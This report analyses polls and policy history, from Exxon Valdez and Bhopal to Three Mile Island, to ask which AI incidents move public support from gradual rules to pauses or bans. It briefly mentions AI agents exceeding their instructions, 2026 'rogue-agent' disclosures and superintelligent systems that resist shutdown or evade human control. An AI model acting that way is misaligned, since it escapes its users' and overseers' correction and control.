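# What kinds of AI incident shift public support from gradual to drastic regulation

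## What is the difference between gradual and drastic regulation, and how is support for each measured?

An AI incident is a publicly known event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does. Examples include a driverless car injuring a pedestrian and a program breaking into someone else's computers. Many incidents lead to no government response, some lead to new duties for companies, and a few lead officials to halt a product or prohibit a use. Public opinion is one influence on the response, and researchers study it mainly through surveys.

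Gradual regulation lets a technology continue under certain conditions. Its makers may have to disclose how it works, test it, admit auditors or pay for the harm it does. Drastic regulation stops a use, a product or a whole technology, either temporarily or permanently. A moratorium counts as drastic because it suspends an activity, even though it ends after a set period or once a condition is met.

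Alarm about AI does not always lead people to support drastic measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a national survey of American adults, published in September after warnings that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions. The survey found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

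### A scale of five steps

Opinion data come as percentages and government action comes as laws and orders, so comparing them requires a common scale. This report introduces the response scale below, which pollsters and legislators do not use. It only ranks measures by severity, so step 4 is harsher than step 2 but not necessarily twice as harsh.

1. Disclosure or reporting. Schools must disclose when AI evaluates students, a requirement that fewer than 6% of respondents opposed in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).
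2. Binding safety rules. A company must submit its most advanced models for government review before it releases them.
3. A stop to one use or one firm. A city forbids its police to use face recognition, while shops and phone makers carry on with it.
4. Suspension of a whole class of technology. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator exists, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.
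5. An indefinite ban. The same proposal would prohibit "superintelligent" AI outright, meaning programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down.

Steps 1 and 2 are gradual, and steps 3 to 5 are drastic. The Sanders–Casar proposal fits two steps, so a single figure for its support doesn't separate people who want an indefinite ban from those who only want to wait for a regulator.

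The label a poll gives a policy is a poor guide to which step the policy belongs at. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that polls on AI, asked voters about a "ban" on systems more powerful than today's. Under the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026), building such systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. This policy is a moratorium, which belongs at step 4.

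Steps 2 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. A rule that nobody may release a model before it passes a review looks much like a rule that nobody may build one before research proves it safe. The difference is whether a test exists that a company could pass now. Development can continue under conditions if there is one, but otherwise it stops. Poll respondents seldom learn whether such a test exists. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. A respondent could take that for an ordinary safety requirement, but if nobody knows how to demonstrate such control, the rule would in effect suspend development.

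### Support, salience and policy

Journalists and campaigners often conflate stated support, salience and enacted policy. Stated support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a measure. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Enacted policy is what governments do.

Public support and policy can differ on the same question. In the June survey reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. President Trump nonetheless signed an executive order that set up a voluntary evaluation framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The survey cannot explain this difference because a forced choice between two kinds of review does not measure how many voters would change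 their vote over the issue. If few would, even a large majority puts little pressure on a politician.

Salience would help to explain it but is difficult to measure. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science and technology at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that AI was not at the front of most people's minds. Yam added that on some questions about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" when offered the option. People without a settled view can still form a large majority for a proposal they have just heard of.

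Most of the figures that look like measures of salience actually measure urgency, importance or expectations about politics. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News survey in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. These ratings do not show whether voters rank AI above or below the cost of living. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many gave that rating to protecting workers, and most gave it to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy, so the ratings do not show which goal people would give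 up for another. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but a person can expect that without caring much about AI.

Strong feeling, such as anger, seems a more plausible guide than mild approval to who will attend a hearing or vote on the subject, though it still doesn't show how people rank AI against other issues. The share of Americans who told Rutgers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Behaviour is a better guide still, when people give up time, money or a vote they could have used for something else.

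### How the wording of a question sets the baseline

Stated support is much easier to collect, so most of the available figures measure it, and they vary widely. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 adults the firm interviewed that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause. With the polls already introduced, these surveys give six measurements of public support for something close to step 4.

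| Poll | What respondents could answer | Share for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Rate several approaches one by one, including an immediate pause | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
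| Data for Progress, September 2026, as reported by Common Dreams | Views on the Sanders–Casar proposal by itself | More than two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four options on the pace of development | 30% |

Verasight's wording encouraged support for a pause. The question opened with "Some experts have proposed", which lends the idea authority, and included the reassuring condition that the pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. It mentioned no downsides or opposing arguments. Of the whole sample, 67% supported the pause, including 36% who supported it strongly, and 17% were not sure.

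Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey could support as many approaches as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least about a third must have supported both. The two conflict as immediate policies, because development cannot proceed slowly while it is paused. Many of the people who endorsed a pause were therefore expressing approval of caution in general. The interview also took respondents through lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction, which may have influenced their other answers.

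In the same survey, 64% of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. This figure is easily confused with support for the pause. It includes the 30% of all adults who chose "never", which is the only one of the two answers that corresponds to step 5.

The two polls of September 2026 show how much results can differ between question formats. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal. Quinnipiac found 30% for "stop" and 47% for slowing down, and the other 23% chose one of its two remaining options or gave no answer. Some of the difference comes from the samples and the proposal's content, since Quinnipiac polled all adults and the proposal combined a halt with a new regulator and a ban on superintelligence.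 But Quinnipiac's "stop" was conditional, so it was hardly more extreme than the halt in the bill. The most likely explanation is that many people who agree to a pause when it is the only remedy offered prefer a slowdown when that is also an option.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, similarly summarized its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

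These comparisons are all imperfect because each involves different samples. The AI Policy Institute's survey is more informative because the same 1,007 likely voters compared three policies in pairs. The "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The "guardrails" option required companies to build in safety and security measures, including protections against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The "ban" was the moratorium described above. Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When choosing between the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

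Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed, although the ban's description stayed almost word for word the same. It fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for prohibition, and its results support that reading. They are weaker evidence that guardrails themselves are popular, because the three questions included no arguments against guardrails and mentioned no drawbacks, and "no regulation" was a more extreme position than many opponents of new AI rules would defend. The sample also came from opt-in online panels.

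Support for a ban on local data centres, which house the computers that run AI, fell less. This ban, which is at step 3, won 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails. It kept two-thirds of its support when respondents were offered a regulated alternative, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept one-third. People appear to oppose a nearby data centre more firmly than they oppose more powerful AI, and to be less willing to accept safety standards as a compromise.

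Some survey questions cannot measure support for drastic measures. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development of AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement. With only those two choices, a person who wanted AI stopped had to answer "careful". The Rutgers survey of August 2026 found 59% for strict regulation and 25% for minimal regulation, and the 59% may include people who would prefer a halt. Questions about speed do not show which remedy people want. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, but someone in the 64% might want anything from an extra safety test to an indefinite ban.

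### What would count as a shift

Two-thirds of Americans favoured a pause in the summer of 2025, a year before the rogue-agent disclosures of 2026. Finding a majority for a pause in a poll taken after an incident therefore does not show that opinion shifted. Most people were also already uneasy about the speed of AI development, with 65% saying it was advancing too quickly in a YouGov (2026) poll in late May and early June.

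A real shift towards drastic regulation would have to appear in other measures. More people might choose "stop" when a slowdown or binding standards are also on offer. People might rank AI above other issues (higher salience), or they might vote differently, protest or refuse to use a product. An incident could also raise salience without changing anyone's position on the response scale, and legislators might then pass gradual rules that the public had favoured for years.

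Even with identical wording, a change between two polls has to be large enough to rule out chance. The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range that would contain the true figure in 95% of samples. When two samples are independent, the variances of their results add, so the margin for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For two polls with margins of 3.3 points each:

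√(3.3² + 3.3²) = 3.3 × √2 ≈ 4.7 points

Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, for example, had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds*. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%. If the September poll had a similar margin, the two-point fall is well within the margin of error, and the true share could have fallen, stayed the same or even risen by a point or two.

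The 4.7-point threshold is rather lenient, because about half of all such pairs of polls would miss a true change of exactly that size. A change would need to be about 6.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The calculation assumes a share near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. For an answer near 30%, such as Quinnipiac's "stop", the threshold falls to roughly 4.3 points.

Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the estimates less precise. A margin of error calculated from the number of respondents alone is therefore too small. For 1,397 people, that calculation gives about 2.6 points instead of 3.3. The "design effect" is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults,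 which widens the margin from about 2.7 points to about 3.5.

The 42-point effect of changing the alternative in the AI Policy Institute's survey is far larger than these thresholds. Comparing a stand-alone question from before an incident with a multiple-choice question from after it would therefore mostly measure the change in question format. Repeated questions are safer to compare, and they show that opinion of AI was already worsening before the summer of 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), just enough to be distinguishable from sampling error.

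## How does a sudden accident turn into pressure for new rules?

Accidents are only one source of pressure for new rules, and research on older hazards, such as oil tankers and nuclear reactors, gives some idea of what a sudden accident adds. When an accident leads to new rules, people first notice it and settle on an explanation. Organised groups then take up the issue, someone offers a ready-made proposal, and a legislature or agency decides. Many accidents never get past the first step or two.

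The wreck of the Exxon Valdez is one accident that led to a new law. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about oil spills, but it passed one in August 1990.

### Which accidents attract attention

The usual definition of a focusing event comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). The event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

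The last condition means that nobody has time to prepare an account of the event before the public hears of it. It also excludes some very harmful events. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the definition, because it spread worldwide over months and American health officials were working on it before most of the public noticed. An AI incident that a company investigates privately for months would also fail the condition, unless the disclosure itself counts as the event.

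The number of deaths poorly predicts how much attention accidents get. Aviation produces more focusing events than road travel, although flying is safer. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) attributes this to plane crashes killing many people at once, while car accidents kill a few at a time. Accidents that happen close together also reinforce each other. When the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed transport experts for the 1984 book that introduced the term "focusing event", they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979. A DC-10 had crashed in Chicago that year, a few months after two planes collided over San Diego.

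Psychologists have studied why some hazards alarm people more than others. In surveys in the 1970s, four groups of Americans, including students and experts, rated thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many at once. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. *Perception of risk* (1987), a review of this research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes two main dimensions behind such ratings. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. The higher lay people rated a hazard on dread, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts'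 judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

Slovic also argued that accidents differ in "signal value", which is how much they appear to reveal about the chance of further and worse accidents. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because railways are familiar. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more disturbance if people take it as a sign of catastrophe to come, as many did with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

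Dread is a reason to expect stronger demands after an accident, but not a ban in particular, since "strict regulation" could mean anything from step 2 of the response scale upwards. Signal value is more useful for predicting whether people will demand a ban. Suspending a whole class of technology is a natural remedy when an accident seems to reveal a problem with the class, but people can ask for a new part or operator if the problem seems to be a faulty part or a careless operator.

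### How an explanation takes hold

Few people witness an accident, so most rely on what others tell them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed that information about a risk passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and networks of friends. People at each station filter the information, interpret it and attach values to it. Public alarm can therefore be much greater or much smaller than a technical estimate of the harm would suggest.

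Experts may be the first to filter what people hear about a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide. Farmers used the chemical to fumigate soil and grain, and leaded petrol released it into the air. The public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew petrol was also a significant source. From the start, politicians and reporters heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from air.

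Amplification can lead to stricter regulation, higher insurance costs and suspicion of other technologies. But the public can also take relatively little interest in a serious risk, and Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts as examples. They offered a framework rather than a finished theory, and left open whether it would ever predict how the public responds to a new risk. As it stands, the framework is consistent with either an outcry or silence after the same accident, so it is a weak guide to whether people will ask for a ban or a safety standard.

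*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a more specific process, the availability cascade, in which each person who voices alarm makes the danger more prominent for others, who then voice alarm too. Prominence matters because people judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Some people also take the number of worried people as evidence. Others join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, to avoid disapproval. Activists who understand the process can start a cascade by publicising a striking case.

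If an AI incident set off a cascade of this kind, more people could call for a halt in public than supported one in private. That public support would also be fragile, because doubters might speak up once they saw that others shared their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein thought that such cascades sometimes benefit society. To counter the harmful ones, they proposed better insulating civil servants from mass demands and creating a public database of scientific findings on risks.

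That remedy assumes that people demand drastic rules largely because they are mistaken about the facts. Replying to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people also use risk regulation to endorse one vision of society over another. If so, correcting people's beliefs about an accident would not always reduce support for a ban, and two groups who agreed on what had happened could still want different responses. Kahan and colleagues conceded that leaving such decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis might protect the law from a divisive cultural fight.

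### Who mobilises: evidence from Congress

Widespread alarm puts little pressure on legislators until organised groups take it up. In a 1997 book, Birkland examined how this happened in the United States after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured each event's size, such as deaths and property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then related these measures to changes in attention to the subject, looking for effects within two years. He also checked congressional testimony to see which groups appeared before committees and whether their witnesses mentioned the event by name.

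Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents led to different politics. Earthquakes gave scientists and engineers already working on the problem a chance to argue for better preparation. No comparable group lobbied after hurricanes, and the hearings dealt mostly with relief. Oil spills set organised environmental groups against an organised oil industry. After the Exxon Valdez, environmental groups were much more likely to appear before committees than before, and more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and those who came discussed spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez. The nuclear industry was willing to talk about Three Mile Island, because the accident had done no visible damage and industry witnesses could present it as proof that the safety systems worked.

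Oil companies had good reason to keep quiet. Television viewers saw oiled birds and sea mammals on a coast that many Americans thought of as untouched wilderness, and broadcasters could by then transmit the pictures live from Alaska. Birkland suggests that the spill would have seemed less shocking in an industrial area, and doubts that it would have had the same influence twenty years earlier. The pictures only partly explain the law, because Congress already had bills on liability for spills. Those bills had stalled largely over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, and the spill made it much harder to keep blocking them.

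The resulting Oil Pollution Act was gradual regulation. It increased shipowners' liability, required spill response plans and phased in double hulls, all of which belong at step 2. The closest it came to a drastic measure was a clause that kept any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989 out of Prince William Sound, where the wreck happened. In practice this meant the Exxon Valdez, and other tankers went on carrying Alaskan oil.

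The comparison between oil and nuclear power depends heavily on one very large event in each field. It fits Birkland's view that visible damage helps people who want change, but it cannot separate the effect of pictures of the damage from other differences between the fields, such as how polarised nuclear politics already was by 1979.

### Ready proposals and policy windows

Kingdon's theory explains why the existing bills mattered so much. It describes three largely independent "streams": problems that compete for officials' attention, policies that specialists have worked out as solutions, and politics, including the party balance, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens briefly when the three come together. Policy entrepreneurs, the advocates who push particular solutions, keep a proposal ready for such a moment and then argue that it would have prevented the accident.

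Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, for example, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American right had wanted many of its provisions on criminal law and intelligence gathering for years. The law cannot have come from a careful study of what had gone wrong, because the government took more than a year to set up a commission to investigate the attacks, and the commission did not report until 2004.

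On this theory, an accident leads to a drastic measure only if someone has already developed one and enough politicians are willing to adopt it. If the bills available at the time contain audits and reporting duties, the accident will tend to produce those, even if many people want a halt. The Sanders–Casar proposal could therefore matter even if Congress ignores it now, because supporters of a halt could bring it forward after a later incident.

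Legal and political limits narrow the choice further. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress passed laws on harsher criminal penalties and money for school security, which were among the few remedies it could realistically adopt. Birkland expects the range of proposals to widen immediately after an event and shrink over time. Groups that favour the status quo therefore gain from delay and often argue against acting in haste.

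Even an event that draws enormous attention may lead to few rules meant to prevent another. DeLeo and colleagues listed eleven laws that Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020. The laws provided money, testing, loans and other relief, but were not designed to prevent another pandemic.

### Why change is sometimes abrupt

Most policy changes little from year to year, but sometimes a policy changes a great deal at once. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from evolutionary biology. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) opens with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

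Their explanation starts from the fact that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at a time. They leave most subjects to small communities of officials, experts and interest groups, who make minor adjustments out of public view. When one interest dominates such a community, it holds a "policy monopoly". The monopoly depends on the subject having a favourable public image. Nuclear power, for example, was associated with economic progress and technical expertise. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that the system then works somewhat like a thermostat, using negative feedback to dampen pressure for change.

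The monopoly can break down when the image changes. People who had left the subject to experts feel entitled to a say, and opponents who have lost in one institution can try another, such as a court, a state government or a different congressional committee. The newcomers bring further criticism, which attracts more newcomers. During this positive feedback, even a small event can lead to a large change in policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three was the main cause.

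A drastic response to an AI incident is therefore most likely if the incident changes how people see the technology as a whole and draws in institutions that had not dealt with it before. An incident that does neither should lead to minor adjustments. The theory is about how much policy changes, not how strict the new policy is. The jump in crime spending was a punctuation even though it banned nothing, and a sudden move from no rules to mandatory testing would be one too.

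Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile to which someone slowly adds grains. Most of the landslides are small and a few are huge, but a huge one need not have a huge cause, which is a reason to be careful about crediting new rules to a single accident. Cairney (2011) recounts in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that critics of nuclear power, for example, had been gaining ground since the late 1960s. An accident late in such a process can look far more powerful than it would have been at the beginning.

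### How interest fades

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem tends to move through five stages, known as the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem and hopes for a quick solution. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost or how much they would have to change, and in the fourth their interest gradually declines. Finally another issue replaces the problem, even if nobody has solved it, and attention to it returns only briefly from time to time.

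Downs's cycle suggests that demands for a halt are strongest early, before people have thought much about what they would lose. If a widely used product were banned, people would notice the loss within days. Disclosure rules take away little that the public would notice, so support for them has less reason to fall in the third stage, when people realize what they would have to give up.

Early decisions can still last after attention fades. A new agency, for example, carries on once a legislature has created it. Cairney notes that people may not realise a policy's drawbacks until officials are putting it into practice, when it is harder to reverse. A moratorium is more likely to last if it stays in force until officials certify that the technology is safe, because one with a fixed end date needs fresh support to continue, probably after interest has declined.

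### Identifying focusing events in advance

A fair objection is that much of this reasoning is circular. If researchers call an event "focusing" because attention or a new law followed it, they cannot then explain the attention or the law by saying the event was focusing. This approach also leaves out events that led to neither, which makes accidents appear more influential than they are.

Birkland addressed this by defining a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden, rare, harmful and concentrated. Researchers can judge whether an event meets this definition without knowing what followed, then measure its effects separately. Events that meet it but change nothing stay in the data as failures. DeLeo and colleagues report that most disasters bring some increase in negative attention, but many do not lead governments to consider new action. They also cite evidence that windows for policy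 change tend to open after experience with a problem has accumulated, and seldom after a single event.

This removes the circularity from the definition but does not make the theory predictive. Birkland calls it "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can know how much influence an event will have until its effects appear. Birkland also acknowledges that researchers tend to study fields prone to disaster, which may amount to choosing cases by their outcome. Knowledge of the event and the groups around it might still support a rough forecast. Researchers could test such forecasts by looking for a disaster that drew less attention than an earlier one of similar size and scope. Some people call AI incidents "warning shots" when they expect them to alert the public to a larger danger, but an incident that has just happened is at most a potential warning shot, because its effect on the public is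 not yet known.

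## Why did some chemical and nuclear accidents lead to tighter rules and others to bans?

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have both had accidents that meet the definition of a focusing event. Chemical accidents have mostly led to safety and disclosure rules. After nuclear accidents, some countries decided to close all their reactors, while others only improved their safety equipment. This is close to a controlled comparison because foreign governments were reacting to the same event, so the event alone cannot explain their different policies.

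### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976, a disc designed to burst under excess pressure gave way at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. A cloud escaped for about twenty minutes, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, an account by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. It carried dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant, over the town of Seveso. No people died at the time, but thousands of animals did, and the authorities moved more than 600 people out of their homes, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Seveso chemical disaster*.

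Most of the blame fell on ICMESA and its Swiss owners, Givaudan and Hoffmann-La Roche. EBSCO's *Italian Factory Explosion Releases Dioxin* reports that company representatives told local officials about the accident two days later but did not at first disclose the dioxin.

The ICMESA plant never reopened after the accident. Six years later, in 1982, the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which required operators of hazardous plants to work out what could go wrong, take steps to prevent it and inform the authorities. People living nearby had to be told what to do in an emergency. These duties belong at steps 1 and 2 of the response scale. The rules long outlasted the outcry, and their successors cover some 11,000 sites, according to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026).

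A book chapter from the United Nations University describes the directive as an exchange in which firms behave in certain ways and the authorities in return deem their plants "safe". Gradual regulation of this kind can protect an industry from harsher measures, because firms can tell neighbours who want a plant closed that it meets the official standard.

Bhopal was far deadlier. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, over people asleep in the surrounding neighbourhoods. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Survivors and many investigators blamed the company for letting safety systems fall into disrepair, while Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. The company settled for $470 million in 1989.

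The Bhopal plant never resumed production, and in 1986 India passed a law that gave its central government broad powers over hazardous industry. The United States passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in the same year. It required companies to report which hazardous chemicals they stored and released, and local committees to plan for emergencies. An August 1985 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, also contributed to the American law. The leak sent more than 100 people to hospital and made it harder for Americans to see such accidents as a foreign problem. Most of this response to the accidents belongs at step 1.

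Neither Seveso nor Bhopal led to a general halt of chemical production, and hardly anyone asked for one. The industry makes everything from medicines to fertiliser, and nothing could replace all of its products. Governments could close one plant or restrict one substance and leave the rest alone. Both accidents also had an obvious company to blame. Laguna (2009) observes that people often associate environmental disasters with the names of large companies, such as Union Carbide, Exxon and BP. People who blame a company can demand compensation, prosecutions and closer supervision. Bhopal's survivors campaigned for decades for compensation, prosecutions and a clean-up of the site.

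The victims' lack of influence may help explain why the American law was so mild, since most people who died in Bhopal were poor and lived far from Washington. But it cannot explain the response to Seveso, which is in one of the richest parts of Europe, or why India did not halt its own pesticide industry.

How much a suspension covers matters for AI too. Suspending all AI would be like suspending all chemical production, because it would stop spam filters and medical scanners as well as chatbots. Suspending only the development of more powerful models would leave existing products in use, so fewer people would notice an immediate loss.

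### Which events the chemical industry noticed

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, studied which environmental events drew the American chemical industry's attention. They chose four pairs of similar events between 1962 and 1990 and counted articles about them in the trade magazine *Chemical Week* and two national newspapers. Neither Seveso nor Bhopal was among them, but the results help explain why a named culprit matters.

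*Chemical Week* ran ten articles in a year on Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls that stood on and around an old chemical dump. It ran none on the 1969 fire on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River, although oily waste was burning on the water. Cleveland's newspaper treated the fire as an embarrassment for the city and named no company. The press blamed the Hooker company from the start for burying 21,800 tons of waste at Love Canal.

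The amount of pollution explained little of the attention an accident received. The tanker Burmah Agate spilled about as much oil in 1979 as the Exxon Valdez did ten years later, but the *New York Times* published 31 articles in a year about the first spill and 124 about the second. Hoffman and Ocasio proposed, as hypotheses for later research, that an event gets an industry's attention when outsiders hold the industry accountable or insiders worry about its image, and that attention lasts if insiders and outsiders keep disputing who is responsible. The study covers only eight events, and its counts from the trade magazine range from zero to ten, so it cannot support much more than hypotheses.

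Two of their cases, Love Canal and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), had different legal consequences. Love Canal was a dispute about who should pay for dumped waste, and in 1980 Congress passed the "Superfund" law, which taxed chemical companies and made polluters liable for cleaning up such sites. *Silent Spring* attacked a product, the pesticide DDT, and the government stopped most American uses of it in 1972, after ten years of further research and campaigning. In both cases the remedy matched the complaint. Superfund is gradual regulation, while the DDT decision belongs at step 3.

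### What three nuclear accidents did to opinion

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but nobody died. Before the accident, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. Their lead shrank to 1 point shortly afterwards and recovered to 19 points by August. Opponents then led briefly, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters were ahead again by 12 points. These figures come from Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls.

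In the same polls, between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15–20% wanted to shut all plants permanently. When a question promised better safety standards, only 21–26% objected to new licences. Opposition to building more plants varied by 40 points depending on the assurance of safety in the question. The AI Policy Institute found an effect of almost exactly the same size when it changed which alternative to an AI ban it offered. Majority support for a conditional pause is therefore not unique to AI, and it can coexist with very little support for a permanent ban.

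American regulators paused the licensing of new reactors for about a year while they wrote stricter rules. The pause roughly matched what the majority said they wanted in polls, but that does not prove that the polls influenced the decision. Reactors already in service mostly kept running. Utilities had ordered their last new reactor in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot explain why orders had begun to fall.

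Chernobyl was much worse. In April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, and about 2,000 more people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

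To compare the effects of the three accidents, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used an acceptance score that leaves out people with no opinion:

acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

A score of 0.5 means the two sides are equal. The median country's score fell by 0.11 after Three Mile Island, 0.33 after Chernobyl and 0.17 after Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the researchers had data for 11, 17 and 32 countries respectively, and the questions varied.

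A survey by the polling network WIN-Gallup, taken within a month of Fukushima, suggests a smaller change. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries outside Japan. Support for nuclear energy was 46.5%, while 51% said they had supported it before the accident. Latré and colleagues thought the survey more likely to overstate the change than to understate it, because people's memory of their own earlier opinions is unreliable and the survey had just reminded them of the accident.

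Neither study found that a country's physical situation explained much. Latré and colleagues found larger falls in countries closer to Japan, but the pattern disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Whether a country had reactors made no significant difference to the fall. Bauer and colleagues instead emphasise memory. Across 11 countries, the sizes of the falls after Chernobyl and Fukushima were closely correlated (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). Eleven countries are too few to show that memory was the cause, and a strong anti-nuclear movement that lasted from 1986 to 2011 could produce the same correlation.

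### The same accident in different countries

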